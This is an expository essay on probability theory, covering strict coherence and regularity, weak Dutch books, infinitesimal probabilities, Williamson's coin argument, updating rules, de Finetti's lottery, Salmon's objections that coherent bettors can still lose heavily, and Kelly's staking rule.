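In de Finetti's arrangement he isn't free to decline, so he might try quoting slightly above 0 instead, say 0.01 for the draw. The opponent can then make him buy the $100 bet for $1, and he is sure he will lose the dollar. Quoting 0 exposes him only to a loss that he is sure will not happen, so it is the better policy as long as his credence really is 0. The dominance argument therefore requires some other reason for thinking that his credence should not be 0.

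### Carnap's reason

Carnap's reason, as Flaminio and colleagues summarize it, was that possible events may happen, however unlikely they are. This reason had nothing to do with betting. On this view, a credence of 0 in a draw is a mistake about draws, and the free bet is only one of its consequences.

Carnap regarded coherence as a minimum and added further axioms to it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon (1979), in *Propensities*, thought Carnap was right to look for further axioms but found the justifications for them "odd, various, and unclear". In the end, Carnap appealed to "inductive intuition" to justify them. His system also gave every universal generalization a degree of confirmation of 0 in a universe with infinitely many individuals, whatever the finite evidence. Salmon objects that if "All beings are imperfect" gets 0, then "There exists a perfect being" gets 1, which is no use in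 a theory of scientific confirmation.

Regularity also requires a decision about which cases are possible. Shimony's definition refers to a "possible eventuality", and the strength of the requirement depends heavily on what counts as one. If only the cases that the agent takes seriously count, the requirement is very weak. If everything that logic allows counts, he must give some credence to the claim that water is not H₂O, because logic alone does not rule it out. Hájek, in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, distinguishes logical regularity from metaphysical regularity, which covers only what could really have been the case. Only logical regularity requires the claim about water to have a positive probability. Hájek considers defences of regularity as a norm of rationality and concludes that strict coherence is untenable.

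### A fortune against nothing

In a review of D. H. Mellor's *The Matter of Chance* (1971), Salmon argued that 1 is never a reasonable betting quotient. Mellor had written that if a deterministic law ensures that every event of kind A comes with an event of kind B, it would be unreasonable to bet any money against B happening, whatever the odds.

At a quotient of 1, the agent puts up the whole stake and the opponent puts up nothing. Salmon asked whether someone who knows that all A are B should risk a billion marks to win a pfennig (a hundredth of a mark), a grain of rice, or nothing at all if the next A is a B. He doubted that anyone ever has "knowledge" of this kind. Mellor could not dismiss these bets as fanciful, because his gambler had to bet under rules like de Finetti's.

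The example relies on a distinction between two quantities that Carnap had hoped to equate, which Salmon calls the "fair" and "rational" quotients. The fair quotient equals the actual frequency of the outcome. The rational quotient is the most reasonable one for a gambler to name, given what he knows, if he is forced to bet. A reasonable estimate of how often copper objects are good conductors of electricity may well be 1, but if the gambler has any doubt that this estimate is correct, his rational quotient should be below 1.

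This is persuasive as a warning against claiming complete certainty about the world, but it supports strict coherence less well. Regularity rules out staking a billion marks against nothing, but it can allow staking them against a pfennig, which seems nearly as foolish. An agent with a credence of 0.999999999999 that the next A is a B satisfies regularity, and he should still accept the second bet. A billion marks is 100 billion pfennigs, so his expected loss is only a tenth of a pfennig, and his expected gain is almost a whole one.

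Quoting less than 1 doesn't make him safe either when the opponent can set any stake she likes. Suppose he quotes 0.999 for the claim that a certain copper wire conducts, and she sets the stake at a billion marks. She buys the bet for 999 million. If the wire conducts, he pays her a billion and loses a million marks. Salmon's example is alarming largely because the stakes are so high, and Gillies would have limited them from the beginning. Salmon makes a separate complaint about coherent bettors who lose fortunes at ordinary odds.

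### Why the agent may see nothing wrong

The case against strict coherence is that the agent expects to lose nothing from any weak Dutch book. For example, he has a credence of 0 in a draw, so he expects to lose nothing by giving away a bet on it. In a weak Dutch book, his results are zero or negative in every case, but their average, weighted by his own probabilities, is zero. The cases in which he loses must therefore have a total probability of 0. Corsato and colleagues credit this result to Crisma (2006) and call it "very reassuring", since an agent who cannot win is at least nearly sure that he won't lose.

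He couldn't say this about a Dutch book. However confident he is about the match, he can deduce by logic alone that he will lose. With a weak Dutch book, he can deduce only that he cannot win and that he would lose in at least one possible case. Whether he should worry about that case depends on his opinion of it, which he has already given.

This difference matters for the version of the Dutch book argument based on Armendt's divided-mind inconsistency, in which an agent values the same thing in two ways. The agent who gives away the bet on a draw values two different things equally: having a bet that pays $100 if there is a draw, and having no bet. There is no contradiction in being indifferent between things one knows to be different, and people often are. So someone can consistently accept this argument for the probability axioms and reject the corresponding one for regularity.

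But the reassurance depends entirely on the agent's own credences. If he was wrong to rule out a draw, he is equally wrong about his chance of losing the bet. Crisma's result shows that he is not inconsistent, but it gives no evidence that draws don't happen.

The claim that an agent is sure to break even also weakens when he states a range of probabilities instead of an exact number. Someone with no information about a match might give a draw a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Corsato and colleagues show that if such an agent is open to a weak Dutch book, his lower probability of a loss is still 0, but his upper probability can be as high as 1.

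Corsato and colleagues don't find weak Dutch books attractive, and they admit that it is hard to explain, on betting grounds alone, why anyone should accept one. But they regard betting as a way of eliciting beliefs rather than a model of real gambling, and they note that probabilities satisfying Kolmogorov's axioms can be open to weak Dutch books without anyone who works with the axioms noticing. De Finetti wasn't persuaded by strict coherence either. Most later writers dropped it, largely because it becomes very restrictive when there are infinitely many cases. That is a good reason not to adopt regularity as a universal law, but it hardly applies to a football match with three results.

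### Buying and selling on either side of the quotient

One proposal tries to allow credences of 0 without requiring the agent to give bets away. It uses an interpretation of prices that goes back to Peter Walley, on which the agent commits to buying at any price below his quotient and selling at any price above it, but not to trading at exactly that price. If his quotient for a draw is 0, he no longer has to give away the $100 bet.

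He does have to sell it for a cent. He then gains one cent if either side wins and loses $99.99 if they draw. Since he can now gain something, this is not a weak Dutch book, and the same adjustment removes every other weak Dutch book. Corsato and colleagues point out that the original bets remain as a theoretical limit. More seriously, the agent's position has barely improved, because he is now making Salmon's bet of a fortune against a pfennig on a smaller scale.

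A professional bookmaker would refuse both bets. Bookmakers and insurers want a worthwhile expected profit, and a weak Dutch book has an expected profit of zero at best. Corsato and colleagues conclude that weak Dutch books occur only occasionally in real betting.

### What a quotient of 0 costs

An opponent who finds a weak Dutch book is not guaranteed a profit, because the agent may break even, but she effectively has a free lottery ticket. If her credence in a draw is 0.25, the $100 bet is worth $25 to her and costs her nothing. Had the agent quoted 0.01, she would have paid $1 for the bet and expected to gain $24. By her estimate, moving from a weakly coherent quotient to a strictly coherent one saves him only $1. The other $24 comes from their disagreement about how likely a draw is, which strict coherence does not settle.

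The free bet, at a quotient of 0, is special because she cannot lose it, so she needs no money and hardly any opinion. If she thinks there is any chance of a draw, she should take the bet at the largest stake he will allow. At a quotient of 0.01, by contrast, she risks her own money and needs to be reasonably confident that draws are more common than he thinks.

People can end up in this position without having extreme beliefs. Someone with a credence of 0.003 in a draw who rounds to the nearest percent will quote 0, and anyone can then take bets on a draw from him for nothing. His credences are regular but his quotients are not, so he can fix the problem by quoting another decimal place, whereas an agent who is certain that there will be no draw would have to change his credence.

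## Strict coherence with infinitely many possibilities and after learning

An agent can always give each result of a match a probability above 0 when there are three possible results, but he may not be able to when there are infinitely many, however many decimal places he uses. Suppose an infinitely thin dart is certain to land at one point on a line a metre long. The agent can't give every point a positive probability, whatever he thinks of the thrower's aim.

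This is because, for any whole number n, fewer than n points can have a probability above 1/n. The probabilities of n such points would add up to more than 1. So at most one point has a probability above ½, at most two have a probability above ⅓, and so on. Every positive number is greater than 1/n for some n, so by going through these groups in order, we could number all the points with a positive probability first, second, third and so on. But Georg Cantor proved that no such numbering can include every point on a line, which is what it means to call the points "uncountable". All but countably many of them must therefore have probability 0.

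The agent must therefore be willing to give away a bet on almost any exact point. In practice nobody could settle such a bet, because every ruler has limited precision. If the bettors measure to the nearest millimetre, there are about a thousand cases, and the agent can give each a positive probability.

Infinitely many possibilities can all have positive probability. For example, the first head in a series of fair coin tosses could come on any toss, and the probabilities for the first toss, the second, the third and so on are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which are all positive and add up to 1. But infinitely many exclusive possibilities cannot all have the same positive probability p, because any group of more than 1/p of them would have a total probability above 1.

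### Infinitesimal probabilities

Some defenders of regularity respond by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than 0 but smaller than ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson defined infinitesimals rigorously as part of the hyperreals, which extend the real numbers and obey the same rules of arithmetic. The hyperreals also include infinitely large whole numbers. If H is one of these, H possibilities can each have probability 1/H, for a total of 1.

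Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2011), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, apply the idea to a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. They want every ticket to have a probability, and the probability of any set of tickets to be the sum of the individual ones. Real numbers cannot do this, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities add up to more than 1, and zeros add up to 0. They conclude that a theory of this lottery needs infinitesimals.

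The method also works for the dart. As Howson (2019) recounts in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, Bernstein and Wattenberg showed that every point on the line can have the same infinitesimal probability. The probability of landing in any ordinary interval then differs from its length by at most an infinitesimal. The size of each point's probability is rather arbitrary, since it depends on a choice made in constructing the model.

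An agent with these credences is strictly coherent. He sells a $100 bet on the midpoint for an infinitesimal price, so he gains something if the dart lands anywhere else. But his gain is smaller than any fraction of a cent, and he still risks $100, so selling the bet is not noticeably better for him than giving it away.

Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, argues that there can be too many possibilities to give each one a positive probability, even an infinitesimal one. Suppose we arrange the possibilities in some order and consider, for each one, the probability that something earlier in the order happens. If every possibility has a positive probability, as regularity requires, this probability must rise with each later possibility, so it must be a different number for each. Regularity therefore fails if there are more possibilities than numbers in the system. A defender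 of regularity can switch to a larger system of numbers, but for any system there is a set of possibilities too large for it.

### An infinite run of heads

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals fail in a much simpler case. Someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss after the first lands heads. His argument is:

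1. All the tosses land heads only if the first does and all the later ones do too. The tosses are independent and the first has probability ½ of landing heads, so x = ½y.
2. The two runs of heads are events of exactly the same type, except that one starts a second later. They should therefore be equally probable, so x = y.
3. It follows that x = ½x, and the only solution is x = 0.

Infinitesimals obey the same arithmetic, so allowing them does not change the conclusion that an infinite run of heads has probability 0, even though it is possible. To support the second step, Williamson adds another fair coin, whose first toss happens at the same time as the original coin's second toss. An infinite run of heads should be equally probable on either coin, since the starting time makes no difference. An infinite run on the new coin should also be as probable as heads on all the original coin's tosses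 after the first, since the two sets of tosses happen at the same times.

Howson rejects the second step. Every toss lands heads in only one sequence of results, but every toss after the first lands heads in two, because the first can land either way. If each sequence has the same infinitesimal probability, y is therefore twice x. Howson thinks Bernstein and Wattenberg had in effect refuted Williamson decades earlier by showing that such an assignment is consistent.

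This shows that the regularist does not contradict himself, but Williamson's point was about physics. Two different sets of sequences can describe physically similar processes. If the laws of nature are the same at all times, and chances depend only on them and the local conditions, a run of heads should not become more probable by starting a second later.

A spinner raises the same problem without an infinite series of tosses. Starting from one point on the rim, we can mark infinitely many points, each a fixed distance further round than the last, with the distance chosen so that no mark falls on an earlier one. Rotating the whole set by that distance moves each mark onto the next, so the rotated set contains every original mark except the first. Rotating a set should not change its probability on a fair spinner, so the first mark must have probability 0.

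Howson accepts that infinitesimal probabilities break these symmetries, but he considers the infinitesimal discrepancies a "more-than-acceptable margin of error". However, this defence works equally well for ordinary probabilities, whose error in giving the run of heads 0 instead of an infinitesimal is just as small. Someone who wants infinitesimals because 0 is not accurate enough cannot easily dismiss other infinitesimal errors.

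Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, object to the set-up instead. Nobody has observed an infinite sequence of tosses, and numbering the tosses 1, 2, 3 and so on is a choice of mathematical model. They prefer a model with H tosses, where H is an infinitely large whole number. Without the first toss there are only H − 1 left, so the shorter run is more probable. They acknowledge that this is not the sequence Williamson described. They argue more broadly that physical intuition does not determine a single model of a fair spinner, so we may give up some rotational symmetry to keep regularity. Pruss, whom they criticise, would rather give up regularity than the symmetries.

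That description of the choice seems fair. Williamson's argument shows that keeping regularity means giving something up, even when infinitesimals are available, but it does not prove that regularity is inconsistent.

### Hájek's case against regularity

In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek argues that strict coherence is untenable because regularity conflicts with Bayesian decision theory, according to which a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. If he is right, a theoretical norm about credences is inconsistent with a practical norm about actions, though both seem plausible.

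Pascal's wager shows how regularity can cause trouble for decisions. Suppose a stranger promises an agent an infinitely valuable reward in return for $5. If the agent gives the promise any positive real credence, paying has infinite expected utility. But refusing might also bring an infinite reward, perhaps because some other power rewards thrift. If the agent gives that possibility positive real credence too, both acts have infinite expected utility and the theory cannot rank them. Without regularity, the agent could give both possibilities credence 0, and would then keep the $5.

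What regularity requires here depends on which of Hájek's two versions we use. Logical regularity requires the agent to take both rewards into account, because neither story contains a contradiction. This seems to demand too much open-mindedness. Metaphysical regularity lets him dismiss the rewards if they could not really have happened, but he may have no way of knowing whether they could. This version seems to demand too much knowledge, since he might violate it through ignorance rather than a mistake in reasoning.

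The agent also cannot avoid the problem by leaving some credences vague or undefined. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek proves that every probability assignment has uncountably many "trouble spots", which are genuine possibilities whose probability is 0, infinitesimal, vague or undefined.

He uses this result against the definition of conditional probability as P(A and B) divided by P(B). Suppose the agent thinks all points equally likely and learns that the dart landed exactly at either the midpoint or a quarter of the way along. His credence in the midpoint should presumably now be ½, but the definition gives 0 divided by 0. De Finetti's approach handles this case better, because a conditional bet can have a price of ½ even when its condition has probability 0. The multiplication law still holds, because 0 = ½ × 0.

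### Learning something for certain

Even with three possible results, a strictly coherent agent can lose his strict coherence by learning something. The usual rule for learning is conditioning. When the agent learns that B is true, his new credence in A is his old conditional credence P(A | B).

Suppose his credences are 0.5 in a home win, 0.3 in a draw and 0.2 in an away win. A friend who has seen the score tells him only that the home side avoided defeat. If he conditions on this, his new credences are 0.625 in a home win, 0.375 in a draw and 0 in an away win. He was strictly coherent before, and is now only weakly coherent. He would give away a bet that pays $100 if the away side won, and if his friend misread the score, he could owe the $100. Further conditioning cannot correct the mistake, because it never raises a credence of 0.

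He could avoid this by changing his credences in some other way, but there is a betting argument against that too. Ramsey and de Finetti both endorsed conditioning without giving an explicit coherence argument for it, and Skyrms credits the missing argument to David Lewis. An opponent who knows how the agent plans to change his credences can make a conditional bet with him either now, at his conditional quotient, or by waiting and betting only if the condition turns out to be true. If the two prices differ, she buys at the lower and sells at the higher.

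For example, suppose his quotient for a home win, conditional on the home side avoiding defeat, is 0.625, but he plans to raise his quotient for a home win to 0.70 if he hears that the home side avoided defeat. The opponent buys a $1 conditional bet on a home win from him now for 62.5 cents and, if the condition holds, sells him a $1 bet on a home win for 70 cents. He loses 7.5 cents if the home side avoids defeat and breaks even if it does not, so these two bets form a weak Dutch book. To turn it into a Dutch book, she also sells him a bet with a 7.5-cent stake on the home side avoiding defeat, at his original quotient of 0.8. He pays 6 cents for this bet and loses 6 cents overall whatever happens.

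This is a problem for a defender of strict coherence, because avoiding Lewis's book requires conditioning, and conditioning on anything that could have been false produces a credence of 0 in something possible. One response is to remove cases from the list of possibilities once the evidence has excluded them, so that regularity covers only the cases that remain. This is reasonable if the evidence is beyond doubt, but it does not help with the friend who misreads the score.

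Regularity does have one advantage before any learning takes place. *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation* (2021) points out that an agent with regular credences has exactly one way to follow Bayes' rule, whereas an agent with irregular credences has many, because the rule doesn't constrain what he should think after learning something he gave credence 0.

### Jeffrey's rule

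Richard Jeffrey's solution was to let evidence raise a credence without raising it all the way to 1. In his example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident about its colour without being sure. Jeffrey's rule keeps the conditional credences fixed and adjusts everything else to fit:

new P(A) = P(A | B) × new P(B) + P(A | not B) × new P(not B).

Suppose the friend is on a bad phone line, and the agent ends up 95 percent confident that the home side did not lose. His credence in a home win becomes 0.625 × 0.95, or about 0.594, his credence in a draw about 0.356, and his credence in an away win 0.05. All three are still positive, so he remains strictly coherent. If the new P(B) is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

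The drawback is that the order in which he receives the evidence can affect his final credences. Suppose he starts again from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One phone call leaves him 90 percent confident that the home side did not lose, and another leaves him 90 percent confident that the match was not a draw.

| Order of the calls | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoided defeat", then "not a draw" | 0.764 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
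| "Not a draw", then "avoided defeat" | 0.779 | 0.121 | 0.100 |

He always ends up exactly 90 percent confident of whatever the second call was about. With ordinary conditioning, he would be certain of a home win in either order.

Defenders can reply that the two orders involve different evidence. His 90 percent confidence reflects both what he heard and what he already believed, so a call that leaves him 90 percent confident on one occasion might leave him more or less confident on another. If we describe each call by how much it multiplies his odds, the order makes no difference. But then he has to judge the strength of the evidence separately from his earlier opinions, and Jeffrey's rule includes no method for doing this.

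Skyrms describes an attempt to derive Jeffrey's rule from conditioning. On this account, the agent learns for certain that his probability for B is now 0.95, and he conditions on that fact. This may justify the rule, but it brings certainty back, since the agent is now certain about his own credences, though still regular about the match.

### De Finetti's lottery

De Finetti did not need these repairs, since he allowed possible events to have probability 0. He also thought an agent could reasonably regard every ticket as equally likely to win a lottery with one ticket for each whole number. With real-valued credences, each ticket must then have probability 0 of winning, while the probability that some ticket wins is 1.

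These credences violate countable additivity, which extends the addition rule from two exclusive propositions to an infinite list of them. The probability that one proposition on the list is true must equal the sum of their probabilities. In the lottery, that sum is 0, although some ticket is certain to win. Kolmogorov's standard theory includes the axiom, but de Finetti rejected it because it forbids treating the tickets equally. It requires some finite set of tickets to have at least 99 percent of the probability, even though infinitely many tickets are left over. De Finetti saw no reason why logic should require anyone to hold such an uneven opinion.

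An opponent can take a bet from him on every ticket, for nothing, with each bet paying her $1 if its ticket wins. One ticket has to win, so he is certain to lose $1. If she takes only finitely many of these bets, he loses only if one of those tickets wins, so the bets form only a weak Dutch book.

Bayesians who argue against de Finetti's view that probabilities need not be countably additive rely mainly on coherence, the standard he developed. Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, finds this ironic and considers their argument mistaken. De Finetti's test covers only finite sets of bets. This limit matters because finitely many bets with an expected gain of zero always have a combined expected gain of zero, but infinitely many need not. In the lottery, each bet has an expected gain of zero, yet the whole set loses $1 in every case. Inferring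 that the whole set must be fair because each bet is fair requires assuming something very close to countable additivity, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Skyrms, however, remarks that the Dutch book argument works just as well for countable additivity as for the ordinary addition rule. The disagreement is about whether the package principle applies to infinite sets of bets or only to finite ones. De Finetti's agent is incoherent only if it applies to infinite sets. Bartha (2004), in *Countable additivity and the de Finetti lottery*, tries to reconcile the two positions by slightly generalising the betting framework so that an agent may give up countable additivity for this lottery.

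Learning causes a more serious problem for de Finetti, because it arises with only two bets. Suppose a fair coin determines how someone draws a whole number. If it lands heads, the number is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛ and so on. If it lands tails, the number comes from de Finetti's lottery, where each number has probability 0. The agent will hear the number but not how the coin landed. Every number has positive probability given heads and probability 0 given tails, so conditioning on whichever number he hears makes him certain of heads. He knows this in advance, yet his credence in heads before he hears the number is only ½.

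If he plans to condition on whatever number he hears, an opponent who knows this can buy a $1 bet on heads from him for 50 cents before the draw, then sell him the same bet for $1 after he hears the number. The payouts cancel and he loses 50 cents, whatever the number and however the coin landed. Infinitesimal probabilities would not help, because he would still become all but certain of heads, short by only an infinitesimal, and would lose almost exactly as much. If he plans not to condition on some particular number, an opponent who knows this can use Lewis's Dutch book against him instead, since every number has a positive probability.

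De Finetti's definition of coherence does not cover these losses, because it applies only to quotients at a single time. But the losses make it hard to combine his lottery with the usual account of learning. Howson concludes that agents who reject countable additivity have to reject conditioning as a general rule. In a later paper, *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson 2024), he favours a condition weaker than countable additivity that would still exclude de Finetti's lottery.

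## Salmon's objection that coherent bettors can still lose heavily

An agent can be strictly coherent, learn by conditioning and still lose heavily at ordinary odds. Wesley Salmon returned to this problem in several works between 1967 and 1990. He had studied under Hans Reichenbach, who identified probabilities with long-run frequencies, and he expected a theory of probability to help people make predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, his 1967 book *The Foundations of Scientific Inference* set three tests for any interpretation of probability. The numbers must obey the axioms, people must be able to find out what they are, and they must be of practical use in prediction. He thought that personalism, which treats probabilities as a person's coherent degrees of belief, passed the first two tests but failed the third. He complained that it "tolerates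 any kind of inference from the observed to the unobserved".

### Breaking even at the true chance

The best-known numbers come from Salmon's 1979 reply to D. H. Mellor. Mellor wanted to explain why a person's credence in an event should equal its chance (its physical probability). He argued that a gambler whose betting quotient equals the chance will break even over a long series of bets. Salmon agreed that credences should match chances, but he thought Mellor was using "break even" in a strange sense.

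Suppose a gambler buys N bets, each with stake S and quotient q, and wins a fraction f of them. He gains S − qS on each of the fN bets he wins and loses qS on each of the others, so his total gain is

G = fN(S − qS) − (1 − f)NqS = NS(f − q).

Salmon writes the stake as u₁ + u₂, the gambler's contribution plus the opponent's, and the quotient as r, so G = N(u₁ + u₂)(f − r).

Mellor's net profit per unit stake, f − q, is the total gain divided by the total both players staked in all N bets. If the bets are independent and each has chance p of winning, the law of large numbers makes it very probable that f will be close to p after enough bets. A gambler with q = p can therefore expect f − q to be small. But his actual gain or loss is f − q multiplied by the total stake, NS, which grows with every bet.

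Salmon imagines a man who spends an evening tossing a coin at even odds, with each player putting up one mark per toss. He plays 100,000 times and wins 49,500. The stake is two marks, so his total gain is

100,000 × 2 × (0.495 − 0.5) = −1,000 marks.

The bettor loses an average of one pfennig per toss, so he tells his wife that he just about broke even. She is relieved until she learns that he has lost 1,000 marks. Salmon concludes that breaking even, in Mellor's sense, simply means "not losing your shirt too fast".

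This would be a very unlucky evening. With a fair coin, the standard deviation of the total, which measures how far it typically falls from its average, is the square root of 100,000, or about 316 marks. Roughly two evenings in three would end with a gain or loss smaller than that, and fewer than one in a thousand would end with a loss of 1,000 marks or more. Still, Salmon is right about the direction of the effect, because the standard deviation grows with the number of tosses. After a million tosses it is 1,000 marks, although that is only a tenth of a pfennig per toss.

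If the game went on forever, the man's fortune would almost certainly return to its starting value infinitely often, so every loss would be temporary. But it would also reach every possible level of debt, and a gambler who cannot borrow has to stop when his money runs out. If he starts with 316 marks, he has about a one in three chance of running out during the 100,000 tosses.

The man's loss was not due to his quotient, because he was just as likely to win 1,000 marks as to lose them. The example refutes Mellor's claim about what the right quotient guarantees, but it does not show a weakness in coherence.

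Salmon's other criticism of Mellor does involve coherence. The law of large numbers makes it only highly probable that f will be close to p, so Mellor had to explain why the gambler should rely on that probability. He called it a coherent betting quotient so close to 1 that the gambler could act as if he knew he would win. He could not call it a chance, because he was trying to explain why chances should guide belief. Salmon replied that a coherent betting quotient need not be a reasonable degree of belief. For example, someone who has a credence of 0.9 in heads on every toss and treats the tosses as independent is coherently almost certain that about 90 percent of them will land heads.

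### A quotient of 0.9 on a fair coin

Now let this agent bet on a coin that is actually fair. His quotients are 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails. Both are positive and they add up to 1, so he is strictly coherent. He buys a $1 bet on heads for 90 cents, which gains him 10 cents if he wins and loses him 90 cents if he does not. By his own credences, his expected gain is zero. With a fair coin, it is

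0.5 × $0.10 − 0.5 × $0.90 = −$0.40.

So the coherent bettor loses 0.4 per unit of stake on average. The incoherent agent who paid 60 cents to bet on rain and 60 cents to bet against it lost only 20 cents on two bets of the same size.

We can separate this kind of loss from bad luck by splitting the total gain into two parts:

G = NS(f − p) + NS(p − q).

The first part depends on how far the results differ from the chance. It averages zero, and its standard deviation grows with the square root of N. The second part depends on how far the quotient differs from the chance, and it grows in proportion to N. The table shows both for a fair coin and a two-mark stake.

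| Tosses | Standard deviation of the total | Average loss at a quotient of 0.5 | Average loss at a quotient of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 marks | 0 | 80 marks |
| 10,000 | 100 marks | 0 | 8,000 marks |
| 100,000 | 316 marks | 0 | 80,000 marks |

Over a long evening of bets on a coin, a bettor with the wrong quotient loses far more from that error than he is likely to lose from bad luck. His opponent needs to know something about the coin to exploit the error, since his prices alone do not show her which side to take.

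He may never work it out either. Because he treats the tosses as independent, his credence in heads on the next toss is 0.9 whatever the earlier results. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, he conditions on the results and still quotes 0.9.

A coherent agent can even treat past heads as evidence against heads on the next toss, and Salmon complained in 1967 that coherence tolerates this. For example, an agent might always quote, for heads, the number of tails so far plus 1, divided by the number of tosses so far plus 2. He quotes ½ on the first toss and, after 60 heads in 100 tosses, 41/102, or about 0.40. Laplace's rule of succession, which counts the heads instead of the tails, gives 61/102, or about 0.60. Both rules give every finite sequence of results a positive probability, so an agent who follows either one is strictly coherent.

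Salmon gave more everyday examples in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990). Nothing in pure personalism prevents a scientist from giving a hypothesis a very low probability because she has a hangover, or because she dislikes the politics of the person who proposed it. He thought that a sensible personalist betting on a coin would want to avoid Dutch books, but would also want a reasonable chance of winning, or at least of "not losing too much too fast". He used "coherence" to mean only that credences obey the axioms of probability, but requiring strict coherence would not help, as the example of the agent who quotes 0.9 shows.

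### Equal probabilities on unequal evidence

A bettor's loss also depends on the stake, so it can be serious even when the quotient is reasonable. Salmon thought a bettor should ask how often outcomes of this kind occur and how reliable the answer is. He based his distinction between fair and rational quotients on these two questions, and he thought Carnap's theory went wrong by ignoring the second.

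Salmon's example is an urn of coloured balls. A bettor might give red a probability of ½ before anyone has drawn a ball, and still give it ½ after a very large sample in which half the balls were red. Salmon thinks either probability would do for a small bet, but that risking a large part of one's fortune would be foolhardy before the sample and might be rational after it. Philosophers call this the paradox of perfect evidence, because the evidence has greatly improved but the probability has not changed.

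Salmon adds that he would say the same if the stakes were in utility, so his point is not just that a poor person feels the loss of a dollar more than a rich one. This makes his claim hard to defend for a single bet, because the expected utility of betting on the next ball depends only on the bettor's credence in red, which is ½ in both cases.

The claim is more convincing when the bettor commits to many bets at once. Suppose he agrees in advance to buy a hundred bets on red, each costing 50 cents and paying $1 if it wins, with each ball replaced before the next draw. If he knows that half the balls are red, the standard deviation of his total result is $5, and his chance of losing $30 or more is less than one in a billion. If he thinks every proportion of red balls is equally likely, then every number of reds from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The standard deviation is then $29, and his chance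 of losing $30 or more is about 21 percent.

His quotient for a single draw is the same in both cases, but some of his other quotients differ. For two reds in a row, he should quote ¼ if he knows that half the balls are red, and ⅓ if he thinks every proportion is equally likely. So a personalist can reply that the amount of evidence is reflected in a full set of credences, though not in the credence in the next draw alone.

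Evidence also matters when the opponent may know more than the bettor. If the opponent has seen a thousand draws, 80 percent of them red, she will pay the ignorant bettor 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on red, and expect to make 30 cents on each. She has no such advantage over someone who has seen the same draws. If a stranger offers a very large bet on an urn that the bettor knows nothing about, he has reason to worry that the stranger knows more.

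### How much to bet

The coherence theorems assume that the agent values every extra dollar equally, which can lead him to stake far too much. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the agent knows this, and someone offers him even odds on every toss. To maximise his expected fortune, he should bet everything he has on heads each time. His expected fortune then grows by 20 percent per toss, but the first tail ruins him, and his chance of having any money left after ten tosses is 0.6 percent.

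In 1956 John L. Kelly, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, published a rule for choosing stakes in repeated bets. At even odds, the bettor divides his whole fortune between the two outcomes in proportion to his credences. With the 60 percent coin, he puts 60 percent on heads and 40 percent on tails. The two bets partly cancel, so this has the same effect as betting 20 percent of his fortune on heads. If his credences match the frequencies, no other fixed share makes his fortune grow faster in the long run.

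The next table compares this share with others for the same coin. The typical results are for a run in which exactly 60 percent of the tosses land heads.

| Share of fortune bet on heads | Average change per toss | Typical change per toss | Typical result of 100 tosses, starting with $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2% | +1.5% | $4,500 |
| 20% (Kelly's rule) | +4% | +2.0% | $7,490 |
| 40% | +8% | −0.2% | $783 |
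| 50% | +10% | −3.3% | $33 |

All four bettors have the correct credence and a favourable price. The one who bets half his fortune each time has the highest average final fortune, but only because a few very lucky runs produce enormous fortunes. In a typical run he loses almost everything.

A wrong credence makes this worse, because Kelly's rule then recommends the wrong stake. Suppose the agent with a credence of 0.9 in heads follows the rule at even odds on a fair coin. He puts 90 percent of his fortune on heads and 10 percent on tails, so his fortune is multiplied by 1.8 if the coin lands heads and by 0.2 if it lands tails. One head and one tail together leave him with 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 of his fortune, which is equivalent to keeping √0.36, or 60 percent, on each toss. After ten tosses with five heads, $1,000 has become about $6. His credences had led him to expect typical growth of about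 44 percent per toss.

His credence hurt him by making him bet too much, not by making him accept a bad price. Even odds on a fair coin favour neither side, so his average fortune stays the same (½ × 1.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 1).

Gamblers who do not fully trust their credences often bet only half the stake given by Kelly's rule. With the 60 percent coin, this means betting 10 percent, which still gives about three-quarters of the maximum growth. On the fair coin, the overconfident agent would typically keep 92 percent of his fortune per toss instead of 60 percent. Halving the stake is a practical response to Salmon's question about how far to rely on an estimate. The full rule leaves this question out because it uses only the bettor's credence in the next result. At any given odds, it therefore gives the same stake on the urn before and after the large sample.

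### Coherence as a consistency condition

One reply to Salmon is that coherence isn't meant to prevent ordinary losses. A person's beliefs can be logically consistent and all false, and nobody considers this an objection to logic. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, names Gillies and Howson among the philosophers who interpret de Finetti's theory as a logic of partial belief. On their view, the agent who quotes 0.9 has made a mistake about the coin that a theory of consistency can't correct.

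Salmon agreed with much of this. He compared avoiding incoherence to "good housekeeping" and called the result static rationality. Someone who also conditions on new evidence has kinematic rationality. Without that requirement, a person who dislikes the conclusion the evidence supports can adjust other probabilities until they reach one they prefer. The agent who quotes 0.9 meets both standards and keeps losing. Salmon's highest standard, dynamic rationality, requires credences to fit objective facts. In his 1988 essay "Dynamic Rationality", he stated this requirement as a maxim to respect the frequencies.

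Anyone who gives this reply therefore concedes Salmon's main point, that coherence is necessary for rational belief but not sufficient. The reply is a good defence of the Dutch book theorem, but not of the personalists who claimed that a rational person needs only coherence.

Berkovitz argues that de Finetti was not one of them, because de Finetti also expected people to reason rigorously from all the information they have. On this reading, someone who quotes 0.9 after seeing 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would need a very good explanation. But the demand for rigorous reasoning does not follow from the Dutch book theorem.

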